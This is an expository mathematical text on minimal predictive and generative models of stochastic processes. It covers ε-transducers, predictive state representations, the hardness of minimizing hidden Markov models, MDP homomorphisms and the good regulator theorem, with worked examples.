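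Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prove that a state predicts the whole future as well as the complete past does if it predicts the next observation equally well and if the old state and the new observation determine the new state. These conditions involve only one step, so there is no need to check the state against all possible futures, which would be impractical. The second condition is essential. For the lamp with the cycle on, on, off, off, a record of what the lamp will show next predicts one step perfectly. But an observer cannot update this record from the record and the next output alone, because either "on" or "off" can follow an "on".

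### Processes that respond to actions

The behaviour of a system that responds to actions consists of the probabilities of output sequences given action sequences. Rosas and colleagues call this an *interface* and assume that later actions cannot affect earlier outputs. A *transducer* uses a hidden state to realize an interface. It starts in a state drawn from a given distribution. When it receives action $a$ in state $s$, it emits output $y$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $\kappa(y,s' \mid a,s)$.

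A history $h$ now includes both actions and outputs. Two histories are equivalent when

$$P(y_1\ldots y_L \mid h, a_1\ldots a_L) = P(y_1\ldots y_L \mid h', a_1\ldots a_L)$$

for all future actions $a_1\ldots a_L$ and outputs $y_1\ldots y_L$ of every length $L$. The future actions appear as conditions because otherwise the classes would depend on how a particular agent tends to act. The machine built from these classes is the *ε-transducer* of Barnett and Crutchfield, who proved that it is the unique smallest one among sortings of the joint past that predict equally well.

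A channel that alternates between copying and flipping its input bit, for example, has two predictive states. To identify the current state, an observer must know whether the last input and output matched, so the inputs alone or the outputs alone are not enough. A channel that repeats each input one step late also has two states, which store the last input bit. This takes one bit of memory on average if the inputs are fair coin tosses, but none if the input is always 1. The channel alone therefore determines the states of its ε-transducer, but their entropy also depends on the inputs.

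A predictive model can be far smaller than a simulation of the physical system. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that handles a deck of cards but can see only their colours. In a slightly simplified version, the deck has 26 red and 26 black cards, and the robot can either draw and discard the top card or return all the cards and shuffle. A simulation that tracks the order of the cards has to distinguish about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders. A predictive model only needs the numbers of red and black cards drawn since the last shuffle, which gives $27 \times 27 = 729$ states. (In the original version the robot puts each card at the bottom of the deck. The order of the colours then matters too, because the same sequence comes round again.)

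### Beliefs and the two-state source

An engineer often has a model with hidden states and wants to predict its outputs. The observer's *belief state* is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. If $b$ is the present belief, then after action $a$ and output $y$ the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s \kappa(y,s' \mid a,s)\,b(s),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The old belief, the action and the output determine the new belief, so a machine with beliefs as its states is unifilar. Rosas and colleagues prove that it has the same interface as the original transducer, provided that the first belief equals the original starting distribution.

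This machine can have infinitely many states even if the original has only two. The *simple nonunifilar source* takes no actions and works as follows:

| Hidden state | Emits | Moves to | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A | ½ |
| A | 1 | B | ½ |
| B | 1 | B | ½ |
| B | 0 | A | ½ |

Only the move from B to A emits a 0, so an observer who sees a 0 knows that the source is now in A. If the next symbol is a 1, the observer no longer knows the state, because the source may have stayed in A or moved to B.

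Let $b$ be the probability that the source is in B. It emits a 1 with probability $1 - b/2$. The probability that it emits a 1 and ends up in B is ½, whichever state it was in. After a 1, the new probability of B is therefore

$$b' = \frac{1/2}{1-b/2} = \frac{1}{2-b}.$$

Starting from $b=0$ after a 0, this gives ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on:

| 1s since the last 0 | Probability of B | Chance that a 0 comes next | Share of the time |
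|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| $n$ | $\dfrac{n}{n+1}$ | $\dfrac{n}{2(n+1)}$ | $\dfrac{n+1}{2^{n+2}}$ |

The chance of a 0 keeps rising, so no two rows of the table belong to the same predictive state. The ε-machine of this source is a counter that goes up by one with each 1 and returns to zero with each 0. It is still the unique smallest predictor, but it has infinitely many states.

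The entropy of its states is finite because long runs of 1s are rare. Barnett and Crutchfield give a value of about 2.71 bits, compared with one bit for the two hidden states, which are equally likely in the long run. The entropy of the hidden states therefore underestimates the memory needed for prediction.

Other processes need even larger sets of predictive states. *Computational Mechanics* notes that the set can be finite, countably infinite or a continuum, and Rosas and colleagues point out that beliefs about a finite model can form fractal patterns.

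### Predictions as coordinates

Beliefs depend on a modeler's choice of hidden states, and different beliefs can give the same predictions. In Rosario Freytes's chain, for example, certainty about *c* gives the same predictions as an even mixture of *d* and *e*. A *predictive state representation*, which Michael Littman and Richard Sutton introduced in 2001, avoids this redundancy by describing the state only through predictions. A *test* is a sequence of actions and outputs, and its prediction is the probability of those outputs if someone takes those actions.

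*Predictive State Representations* (2012) arranges all predictions in a version of the Hankel matrix, with histories as rows and tests as columns. If the matrix has rank $k$, one can choose $k$ *core tests* whose columns give every other column as a weighted sum. The predictions for the core tests then determine all the others, so two histories have the same $k$ numbers exactly when they are equivalent. The representation thus gives coordinates to the predictive states. To update it after action $a$ and output $o$, one computes for each core test $q$

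$$P(q \mid hao) = \frac{P(aoq \mid h)}{P(ao \mid h)},$$

where $aoq$ is the test that begins with $a$ and $o$ and continues with $q$. The numerator and denominator are both weighted sums of the old core predictions.

If a model with $n$ hidden states exists, $n$ core tests are always enough, because each prediction is a linear function of the belief, as *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows. For the two-state source, the core tests can be "the next symbol is 0" and "the next symbol is 1". Whatever the history, the chance of a 1 followed by a 0 is ¼. If $p$ is the present chance of a 0, its chance after a 1 is therefore

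$$p' = \frac{1/4}{1-p},$$

which gives 0, ¼, ⅓, ⅜ and so on, as in the table. The infinitely many predictive states all lie on a line, and a single number with a simple update rule describes them. As with the function that counts the *a*'s in a string, the number of states is infinite but the rank is only 2.

Tests can also be used to compare the states of different models. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi point out that observations determine the predictive states but generally not a model's hidden states. They replace hand-picked tests with randomly chosen wave-like functions of a block of future observations. If the predictive states form a $p$-dimensional set that meets certain smoothness conditions, the expected values of $2p+1$ such functions distinguish all the states with probability one.

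### Merging the states of a predictive model

Barnett and Crutchfield's theorem compares different ways of sorting the past. The states of a model need not be functions of the past, however, since a machine can also toss coins and store the results. Rosas and colleagues extend the theorem to all *predictive* transducers, those whose state contains no information about the future beyond what the history already provides. In symbols, for future outputs $y$ and future actions $a$,

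$$P(y \mid h,s,a) = P(y \mid h,a)$$

for every history $h$ and state $s$ that can occur together. A transducer that stores the complete history is predictive, and so is one that stores beliefs. It would still be predictive if it also stored a coin toss that never affects its outputs.

Their theorem states that if we merge the bisimilar states of any predictive transducer as far as possible, we get the ε-transducer, up to isomorphism. The main step is a pair of equalities. If $s$ can occur after $h$, then

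$$P(y \mid s,a) = P(y \mid h,s,a) = P(y \mid h,a).$$

The first equality holds for every transducer, because the past affects its future only through its state. The second is the definition of "predictive". Together they imply that $s$ has the same future as every history that can lead to it. These histories are therefore equivalent, so each state belongs to exactly one predictive state.

We still need to show that two states $s$ and $t$ with the same future are bisimilar. They give each output the same probability. Let $h$ and $h'$ be histories that can lead to $s$ and $t$, respectively. After action $a$ and output $y$, the transducer may move from $s$ to several states, but each of these can occur after $h$ followed by $a$ and $y$, so they all have the future of that longer history. The same is true for $t$ and $h'$. Since $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent, they remain equivalent after $a$ and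 $y$. So $s$ and $t$ both lead to the same class with certainty, and we can merge them. We cannot merge any further, because bisimilar states always have the same future.

(Bisimulation must compare the probabilities of each output and next class *together* here. Suppose one state emits 0 and goes to class $C$ or emits 1 and goes to class $D$, with equal probability, while another state pairs 0 with $D$ and 1 with $C$. Their outputs have the same probabilities and so do their next classes, but their futures can differ. The formal definition in the paper by Rosas and colleagues compares the two separately, but their proofs use the joint version.)

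The two-state source shows why the theorem needs a predictive state. After a 0 and then a 1, the next symbol is 0 with probability ¼ given only the history. Given the hidden state as well, the probability is 0 for A and ½ for B, so the second equality fails. A and B are not bisimilar, so merging bisimilar states leaves the two-state machine unchanged instead of producing the infinite ε-machine. The theorem does apply when the state is the observer's belief about whether the source is in A or B.

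Any two faithful models of the same interface reduce to the same machine when their belief states are merged, whatever hidden states their designers chose. An agent whose internal state predicts outputs perfectly under every sequence of actions must therefore make at least the distinctions that the ε-transducer makes. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) go further in *Agentic Information Theory* by assuming that an observing agent builds the ε-machine of its environment. The theorem does not justify this assumption for agents that predict imperfectly or need to predict only what matters for a goal.

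The unique smallest predictive model can have more states than a model that isn't predictive, even when both are finite. The previous section described two different four-state machines that output 0 twice and then either 0 forever or 1 forever. Neither is predictive, because its state contains the result of the coin toss before the output reveals it. A predictor has to distinguish the start, the history 0, the history 00, and the two possible outcomes. Both machines therefore lead to the same five-state ε-machine.

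## Smallest models that generate a random process

A generative model only has to produce every output sequence with the right probability. Its state may contain random outcomes that no observer could infer from past outputs. As a result, it can need far fewer states than a predictor. The two-state source of the previous section generates a process whose smallest predictor has infinitely many states.

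The usual generative model is the hidden Markov model, a transducer without actions. It is a weighted automaton with no negative entries. Its row vector holds the starting probabilities, the matrix for each output holds the probabilities of emitting that output and moving from one hidden state to another, and its column vector consists of ones. Hidden Markov models lack the canonical minimal model that weighted automata have in general, because their entries cannot be negative.

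### Where merging stops

*On the Theory of Stochastic Automata* (Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann, 2021) gives an example that can be built from three coins. Coin $F$ is fair, coin $H$ shows heads two thirds of the time, and coin $T$ shows heads one third of the time. The machine tosses $F$, then picks $H$ or $T$ with equal probability, without revealing which, and tosses that coin before returning to $F$ and repeating. The three states have different chances of heads, so no two are equivalent and none can be merged. Yet the output is a series of independent fair tosses, which a machine with one state can generate.

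Rosas and colleagues describe such cases as local minima. Merging bisimilar states removes states with identical futures, but it cannot remove a state whose future is a mixture of other states' futures. Here $F$ has the same future as an even mixture of $H$ and $T$.

Removing mixtures as well does not always lead to the smallest machine either. Kiefer and Wachter (2014), in *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata*, show this with a *probabilistic automaton*, which reads a string, moves at random and accepts with some probability. Their automaton has six states: a start, four middle states and an accepting state. The first letter selects a middle state. The second letter is $b_1$ or $b_2$, and the chance of acceptance depends on the middle state:

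| Middle state | Chance of acceptance after $b_1$ | Chance of acceptance after $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/2 | 3/4 |

We can plot each middle state as a point in the unit square. B lies halfway between A and C, so we can remove it and have the automaton go to A or C with probability ½ each. That leaves five states, none of which is a mixture of the others. But an equivalent automaton needs only two middle states, at the points $(0,1)$ and $(1,\tfrac12)$. Instead of going to A, it goes to the first with probability ¾ and otherwise rejects. Instead of going to C, it goes to the second with probability ½ and otherwise rejects. Instead of going to D, it goes to each of the two with probability ½. This automaton has four states, and no equivalent automaton can have fewer because the Hankel matrix has rank 4.

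The two new states are more extreme than any of the old ones, so merging or mixing the old states cannot produce them. Geometrically, a designer must find a triangle that contains all the old points, has one corner at $(0,0)$ for rejection, and stays inside the square, since probabilities cannot exceed 1. Only one triangle fits in this example. If D were slightly lower, say at $(\tfrac12, 0.7)$, infinitely many would fit. Each would give a smallest automaton with different probabilities, and renaming states would not turn one into another.

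### A test for the smallest size

To detect redundant states, Rosas and colleagues make a table with a row for each of the $n$ hidden states and a column for each possible future. Each entry is the probability of that future from that state. They call the rank $d$ of this table the *canonical dimension*. For the three coins, the row for $F$ is the average of the other two, so $d=2$. Cakir and colleagues prove that futures of at most $n-1$ steps are enough to determine the rank.

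Rosas and colleagues state that if $d=n$, no transducer with fewer states has the same behaviour. For the proof they cite Cakir and colleagues, whose result shows only that no two states of such a machine are equivalent. The stronger statement is true if the smaller machine must match the original from every starting distribution, but not if the starting distribution is fixed. For example, if we replace $F$ by an even mixture of $H$ and $T$, the machine picks one of the two biased coins at random before every toss. It has two states and $d=2$, so it satisfies the condition, but a one-state machine that tosses a fair coin generates the same process.

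Both biased coins are in use, so every state is reachable in the ordinary sense. But the observer's belief is always an even mixture of the two, so the beliefs span one dimension instead of two. The test therefore needs a second condition, that the beliefs span all $n$ dimensions. The two conditions are Kalman's reachability and observability, in the linear sense, and both hold exactly when the Hankel matrix has rank $n$. In that case no smaller model exists. The converse fails, because a smallest possible hidden Markov model can have more states than the rank of its Hankel matrix.

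### Sides and corners of a square

Suppose a machine picks one of the four sides of a square at random and announces it. It then picks one of the two corners of that side at random and announces that. With a row for each side and a column for each corner, the possible pairs are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 1&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and each pair marked 1 has probability ⅛. (The same matrix is a building block in a proof by Shitov (2016), in *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations*.) The rows of $M$ are those of the lamp with the cycle on, on, off, off, so the rank is again 3.

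How many hidden states does the machine need between the two announcements? If $s$ is the hidden state at that moment, then

$$P(\text{side},\text{corner}) = \sum_s P(\text{side}, s)\,P(\text{corner}\mid s).$$

Each hidden state contributes a rank-one table with no negative entries. The *nonnegative rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it, which is 4 for $M$. Each table covers a rectangle of 1s, as a state of a nondeterministic automaton does. A rectangle that included two diagonal 1s would also include a 0, so the four diagonal 1s need four different hidden states.

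The same argument shows that a probabilistic automaton for the lamp also needs four states.

### Negative probabilities

If the entries can be negative, three states are enough for the square. Row 4 of $M$ is row 1 minus row 2 plus row 3, so the model can represent side 4 by giving states 1, 2 and 3 the "probabilities" 1, −1 and 1. These add up to 1 and give the correct chances ½, 0, 0 and ½ for the four corners.

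Rosas and colleagues call such models *generalised transducers*. They are weighted automata whose letters are pairs of an action and an output. Their vectors and matrices may contain negative numbers, as long as the resulting probabilities are nonnegative. The smallest one therefore has as many dimensions as the rank of the Hankel matrix and is unique up to a change of coordinates. Rosas and colleagues prove that a linear transformation can reduce any model with $d<n$. Their procedure removes only the redundancy among futures, so it leaves the machine with the two biased coins unchanged. A second pass from the starting distribution, as in Kiefer's minimization of weighted automata, reduces that machine to one state.

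According to *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026), control theorists developed the same models under the name "quasi-realization", and machine learning researchers, following Herbert Jaeger, call them "observable operator models" and routinely use them to learn from few samples.

Rosas and colleagues want small models of environments in which to test AI agents, and they conclude that these models are more efficient but less interpretable. A simulator cannot draw a hidden state that has probability −1, so it cannot simulate the model's hidden history, and they call such a model opaque. The simulator can still generate the model's outputs. After side 4, for example, the model gives ordinary probabilities for the corners, and the simulator can draw a corner from them. In general, it can compute the probabilities of the next output, draw that output, update the vector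 and repeat.

The negative numbers in the state also depend on the choice of coordinates. For the square, the state could consist of the chance of corner 1, the chance of corner 2 and the constant 1, as in a predictive state representation. Side 4 then becomes $(\tfrac12, 0, 1)$, and every entry is the probability of something observable. The minus sign moves into the output rule, since the chance of corner 3 is ½ minus the chance of corner 1. The model's real limitation is that it gives no account of the system as being in one definite hidden state at each moment. Such an account helps trace a bad outcome back to its origin. But when infinitely many smallest hidden Markov models fit the same behaviour, each gives a different account, and we cannot tell from the behaviour which is right.

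Using fewer dimensions reduces the work of calculating the probability of a given output sequence, because both kinds of model do this by updating a vector. But it does not necessarily reduce the memory needed to simulate a process. A hidden Markov model only has to store its current state, which takes one bit for the two-state source, whereas a linear model has to store a number that can take infinitely many values.

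An exact linear model never gives a negative probability to an output, but one estimated from data might. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) points out that there is no way to tell whether a learned model will produce negative probabilities.

### The probability clock

For the square, the hidden Markov model needs only one more state than the linear model has dimensions. The gap can also be infinite, as Jaeger showed in 2000 with a process he called the *probability clock*. *Learning Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2017) gives the matrices of a later version by Zhao and Jaeger.

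That version amounts to a clock hand of length 1 with horizontal component $x$ and vertical component $y$. At each step, the process emits $b$ with probability $0.64x^2$, and the hand returns to the horizontal position. Otherwise it emits $a$. In that case $x$ shrinks to $0.6x$, the hand turns by 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees), and its length returns to 1. The chance that the next symbol is $b$ depends on the number of $a$'s since the last $b$:

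| $a$'s since the last $b$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of $b$ | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

A linear model of this process needs only three dimensions. The hand's components $x$ and $y$ change linearly before its length is restored, so the products $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$ also change linearly. These three products determine all the probabilities.

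No hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates the process. During a long run of $a$'s, the chance of $b$ rises and falls with an irrational period of about 5.71 steps, and the swings never die down. In a finite hidden Markov model, an oscillation that persists through such a run must come from hidden states that follow one another in a cycle, so it repeats after a whole number of steps. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices without negative entries, which Jaeger used for his example.

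*Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* reports a general criterion, also found by Jaeger. A linear model has an equivalent finite hidden Markov model exactly when its states fit inside a suitable region that has finitely many corners and that every update maps into itself. (Strictly, the region is a cone, because the lengths of the state vectors don't matter.) In the example by Kiefer and Wachter, the triangle was such a region. For the clock, each further $a$ in effect rotates the region by an irrational fraction of a full turn without shrinking it, which can map a disc into itself but not a polygon.

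The smallest predictor of the clock is an infinite counter, as it was for the two-state source, but the clock has no finite model even if the state is hidden from the observer.

### How hard it is to find the smallest model

Minimizing a weighted automaton takes polynomial time. For probabilistic automata, Kiefer and Wachter proved the problem is NP-hard. Their reduction starts from the geometric problem above, now in any number of dimensions: given points in a cube, is there a solid with at most $\ell$ corners that contains the points and stays inside the cube? They also proved that minimization is in PSPACE, by expressing it as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities in the unknown probabilities.

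Shitov proved that computing the nonnegative rank is exactly as hard as deciding whether a polynomial system has a real solution. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists it among the complete problems for this class, which lies between NP and PSPACE. The hardness carries over to probabilistic automata. If each row of a nonnegative matrix is scaled to add up to 1, an automaton can read a letter for a row, then a letter for a column, and accept with the probability in that entry. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses a similar encoding for Markov chains. The smallest such automaton has a start state, an accepting state and as many middle states as the nonnegative rank. Together with Kiefer and Wachter's upper bound, this means that minimizing probabilistic automata has the same complexity as computing the nonnegative rank.

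Besides hardness, Shitov proved that for every polynomial equation with rational coefficients that has solutions between 0 and 1, there is a matrix whose smallest factorizations correspond one to one to those solutions, ignoring the order of the terms. The set of smallest models of a behaviour can therefore have almost any shape. For example, it can contain exactly two models or form a curve.

In *On Restricted Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues (2016) asked whether an automaton with rational probabilities always has a smallest equivalent whose probabilities are also rational. The answer is no. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Requires Irrationality* (2016) constructs a rational matrix that is a sum of five nonnegative rank-one matrices, but only if some of their entries are irrational. With rational entries, it takes six. When this matrix is encoded as an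 automaton in the way just described, the smallest equivalent automaton has seven states, but the smallest with rational probabilities has eight.

These are worst cases. *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (2014) studies how many consecutive outputs one must observe to construct a smallest model efficiently. According to *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition* (2020), that work gives a method that succeeds for almost all hidden Markov models. The method arranges the probabilities in a three-way table, with directions for the past, the present output and the future. These three are independent given the hidden state, so each hidden state contributes one simple term to the table. Unlike a matrix, a three-way table can usually be split into such terms in only one way, which reveals the hidden states up to their names. The exceptions include the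 important class of models in which the hidden state completely determines the output.

### Gaussian processes

Linear systems driven by Gaussian noise also have many smallest generative models, but these form an orderly family. Anders Lindquist and Giorgio Picci developed a general theory of these models. The one-dimensional case shows the main idea.

Suppose the outputs $y(t)$ have variance 28, and the covariance between outputs is 9 at a distance of one step, 4.5 at two steps, and half as much again at each further step. We look for models of the form

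$$x(t+1) = \tfrac12 x(t) + w(t), \qquad y(t) = x(t) + v(t),$$

in which the noises $w$ and $v$ are fresh at each step but may be correlated with each other. Let $p$ be the variance of the state $x$. To match the outputs, $w$ must have variance $\tfrac34p$, $v$ must have variance $28-p$, and their covariance must be $9-\tfrac12p$. Such noises exist exactly when

$$\tfrac34\,p\,(28-p) \ge \left(9-\tfrac12p\right)^2, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (p-3)(p-27)\le 0.$$

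Every value of $p$ from 3 to 27 therefore gives a one-dimensional model with the same behaviour. The models differ in how much of the output is signal rather than noise. The state accounts for 3 of the 28 units of variance in one model and 27 in another, and no amount of output data can distinguish them. If $p=18$, the two noises are independent, as in the textbook model of a signal with separate measurement noise.

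When the state has more than one dimension, $p$ becomes a matrix of variances and covariances. One model ranks below another if its state has no more variance in any direction. Some pairs can't be ranked, but the family always has a lowest and a highest member. The state of the highest model can be calculated from future outputs. The state of the lowest depends only on past outputs. It is the estimate that a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a hidden signal through noise, computes after running for a long time. So for these processes the smallest predictor has no more dimensions than the smallest generator.

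## Minimal models relative to an observer or a goal

The ε-transducer distinguishes two histories if some sequence of actions, however long, would reveal a difference between them. An observer who can try only some sequences, or an agent who cares about only some outputs, has fewer differences to record. Either restriction can merge more histories or states and so give the same environment a smaller minimal model.

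### Observers with limited tests

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a transducer that also outputs a reward at each step. In a standard example called Tiger, an agent stands before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening gives a reward of −1 and an unreliable clue, "left" or "right". Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. After the agent opens either door, the tiger moves behind a door chosen at random.

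In the theorem by Nixon from the first section, the observer is limited to a fixed family of *probes*. Each probe is a controller with at most $m$ memory nodes that interacts with the environment for $T$ steps. Its current node determines the probabilities of its next action, and the node and the next observation together determine the probabilities of its next node. In the main theorem the controller also has a clock, so its rules can change from step to step. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ of the same length $t$ are equivalent when

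$$P^\pi(o_{t+1}\ldots o_T \mid h) = P^\pi(o_{t+1}\ldots o_T \mid h')$$

for every probe $\pi$ and all later observations $o_{t+1},\ldots,o_T$. The quotient gives every probe the right observation probabilities, and the theorem's claim that it is minimal and unique applies among models whose states are classes of histories. (Generative models with hidden states can be smaller, as the two-state source was.) Removing probes from the family can only make the quotient coarser.

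Nixon computed some small cases exactly, for controllers with one node:

| Problem | Steps | Histories | Classes, with a clock | Classes, without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 4 | 31 | 16 | 11 |
| Tiger | 10 | 2,047 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 3 | 85 | 22 | 22 |

With a clock, almost no histories merge. Tiger has 1,023 histories of fewer than ten observations, and each has a class to itself. Only the full-length histories share a class, because no observations remain to tell them apart. The grid follows the same pattern, with 21 shorter histories and 22 classes. Unsurprisingly, then, planning with the quotient lost no reward in these tests. It also saved no time. For ten steps of Tiger, finding the best policy took about one second on the original problem and twenty minutes with the quotient.

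A one-node controller without a clock must repeat a single action. If it always listens, only the number of "left" clues matters, not their order, and if it always opens a door, the clues carry no information. Unfinished histories therefore fall into $1+2+\cdots+10=55$ classes, and finished histories form one more. With a clock, the controller can open a door first and listen second, so the order of the clues matters. The first clue is then uninformative but the second is not, so "left, right" and "right, left" point to different doors.

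The theorem also has a gap, which Tiger illustrates. Nixon's histories list observations but not actions. After the clue "left", the chance of hearing "left" again depends on whether the controller was listening the first time, but the quotient uses the same transition probability in both cases. The proof needs histories that include the actions, like those of the ε-transducer. With those histories, a limit on memory can coarsen the quotient only if the controllers have no clock. A controller with a clock needs only one node to carry out any fixed sequence of actions, and the responses to all fixed sequences determine the response to any controller that starts after the history. The classes for controllers with a clock are therefore those of the ε-transducer with a horizon of $T$ steps.

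An exact quotient preserves the expected value of any goal that depends only on the observations and actions. For other goals, and for quotients that merge histories which are merely similar, Nixon gives a bound. The distance between two histories is the largest difference that any probe can produce between their distributions of future observations. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average change that turns one distribution into the other.) Let $L_R$ be a number such that the expected reward at any step differs by at most $L_R$ times this difference. If the quotient merges only histories at distance at most $\varepsilon$, each step adds an error of at most $L_R\varepsilon$, so the value $V^\pi$ of a probe in the original and its value $\tilde V^\pi$ in the quotient satisfy

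$$|V^\pi - \tilde V^\pi| \le L_R\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

For Tiger, Nixon takes $L_R = 110$, the full range of the reward, and calls the bound vacuous. With ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows an error of 110, while an agent that only listens loses 10 in total. Strictly, no finite $L_R$ works, because the reward depends on where the tiger is, and a controller's future observations may not. For example, if a controller listens once and then keeps opening the left door, its later observations are equally uninformative whether the first clue was "left" or "right", but its expected reward for opening the door is very different.

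The quotient also depends on the kind of test. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) treats a neural network in training as the machine and further training steps as its inputs. Two copies of the network that give the same answers now count as different if some further training would make their answers diverge. They can diverge because the training algorithm stores running averages of its past corrections, which affect future learning but not current answers. A model that predicts how a network will learn may therefore need to distinguish more states than one that predicts only its current answers.

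### Rewards as outputs

When the agent can see the state of its environment, the environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), and the reward is the only output that needs to be preserved. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) adapted the splitting algorithms for automata to MDPs, starting with blocks of states that have the same rewards. Givan, Dean and Greig later described the result as a bisimulation.

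Suppose a robot moves north, south, east or west on a 3 × 3 grid, and stays where it is if it bumps into a wall. Each move gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches a goal, where it stays and receives a reward of 0. If all three cells in the top row are goals, the cells in each row are equivalent, because only moves north and south change the distance to the goal, so three states are enough, one for each row.

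If only the top right corner is a goal, the grid is symmetric about the diagonal through that corner, but Dean and Givan's method merges nothing. The cell to the left of the goal and the cell below it are mirror images, yet moving east reaches the goal from one and hits a wall from the other. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, solved this problem by letting the actions change their names too. Their *MDP homomorphism* consists of a map $f$ from states to states of the smaller model and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from its actions to actions there, such that

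$$R'(f(s),g_s(a)) = R(s,a), \qquad P'(f(s),g_s(a),f(s')) = \sum_{s'':\,f(s'')=f(s')} P(s,a,s'').$$

The first condition preserves rewards. The second is the Kemeny–Snell condition on lumps, with renamed actions. In the grid, east in one cell can now correspond to north in its mirror image, and the nine cells form six classes, with the same letter for equivalent cells:

| B | A | Goal |
|---|---|---|
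| **D** | **C** | **A** |
| **E** | **D** | **B** |

If each move from the top left corner has a penalty of 2 instead of 1, the two cells marked B no longer have the same reward, so they separate. The cells marked A then separate because one of them is next to that corner, and so do the cells marked D. The minimal model has nine states again, although the grid and the robot's movements are the same as before. If every move had the same penalty forever, one state would be enough.

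Ravindran and Barto prove that a state-action pair has the same optimal value as its image in the small model, and that an optimal policy for the small model can be converted into an optimal policy for the original. The robot can therefore solve the nine-state problem by solving the six-state one and, where several actions correspond to one action in the small model, choosing among them with equal probability.

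Two states with equal optimal values cannot always be merged. B and C are both two steps from the goal, but the robot can stay in B by walking into a wall and cannot stay in C. A homomorphism keeps them separate because it preserves the consequences of every action, including bad ones. A robot that needs only a shortest path could merge B and C and store just its distance from the goal, which takes five states, but it would also need a rule for finding a move that brings it closer. So even with a fixed reward, the size of the minimal model depends on whether the model must evaluate every action or only support choosing the best ones.

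### Why varied goals require a model

If an agent needs so few distinctions to achieve a single goal, when does it need a model of its environment? *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed that every regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. In the proof, a regulator sees the system's state and chooses a response, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy.

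Suppose that in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes chose a response that led to one outcome and sometimes a response that led to another. If it instead always chose the response whose outcome is more common overall, that outcome would become more common still and the entropy of the outcomes would fall, so the regulator was not optimal. Each state therefore leads to one outcome. If several responses produce that outcome, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response in the same state.

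Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that, by this standard, a regulator that merely copies the state or always gives the same response would count as a model of the state. The measure of success is also odd, since a heater that always brings a room to 60 degrees Celsius achieves zero entropy.

Wentworth first lets the regulator receive data about the system instead of its exact state, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator's response then depends on the data only through the *posterior*, the belief state that follows from the data. This still does not show that the regulator computes a posterior internally, because a table that lists the right response to each possible input would behave the same way.

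Wentworth splits the data into two rounds so that the regulator has to store a model in its memory. The regulator sees $x$, stores something about it in a memory $M(x)$, and then sees $y$ before it acts. $y$ can change which decision problem the regulator faces. Suppose an agent works out today that the probability of rain tomorrow is $p$. The next morning, someone offers to sell it a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at price $q$. The agent should buy if $p > q$. If the price is always 0.5, the agent needs to remember only whether $p$ is above 0.5. With three possible prices, it needs to distinguish four ranges of $p$. If every price is possible, the agent must remember $p$ itself, because for any two values of $p$ there is a price between them at which the right decisions differ.

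In general, the theorem requires that for any two different posteriors, at least one $y$ makes the best decisions differ. An optimal regulator must then store different memories for different posteriors. If it also stores as little information as possible, it has no reason to distinguish two inputs with the same posterior, so

$$M(x)=M(x') \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(S \mid x)=P(S \mid x'),$$

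where $S$ is the state of the system. The memory is therefore isomorphic to the posterior. This is the Myhill–Nerode argument again, with the first round of data as the beginning, the second as the continuation and the best decision as the output.

Only half of the result depends on the limit on memory. An optimal agent with unlimited memory might store all its raw data, but it would still have to keep different posteriors apart. The assumption of optimal decisions is harder to drop, because an agent that makes small mistakes can confuse posteriors that rarely require different decisions. The theorem also does not establish how the agent encodes the posterior, or whether the parts of its memory correspond to parts of the system.

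### Hidden variables that different agents share

The posterior in Wentworth's theorem is a distribution over the states of a given system. But two agents can predict the same observations with different hidden variables, as we saw with the smallest generative models of a process. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure of finding its hidden variable in another agent's model.

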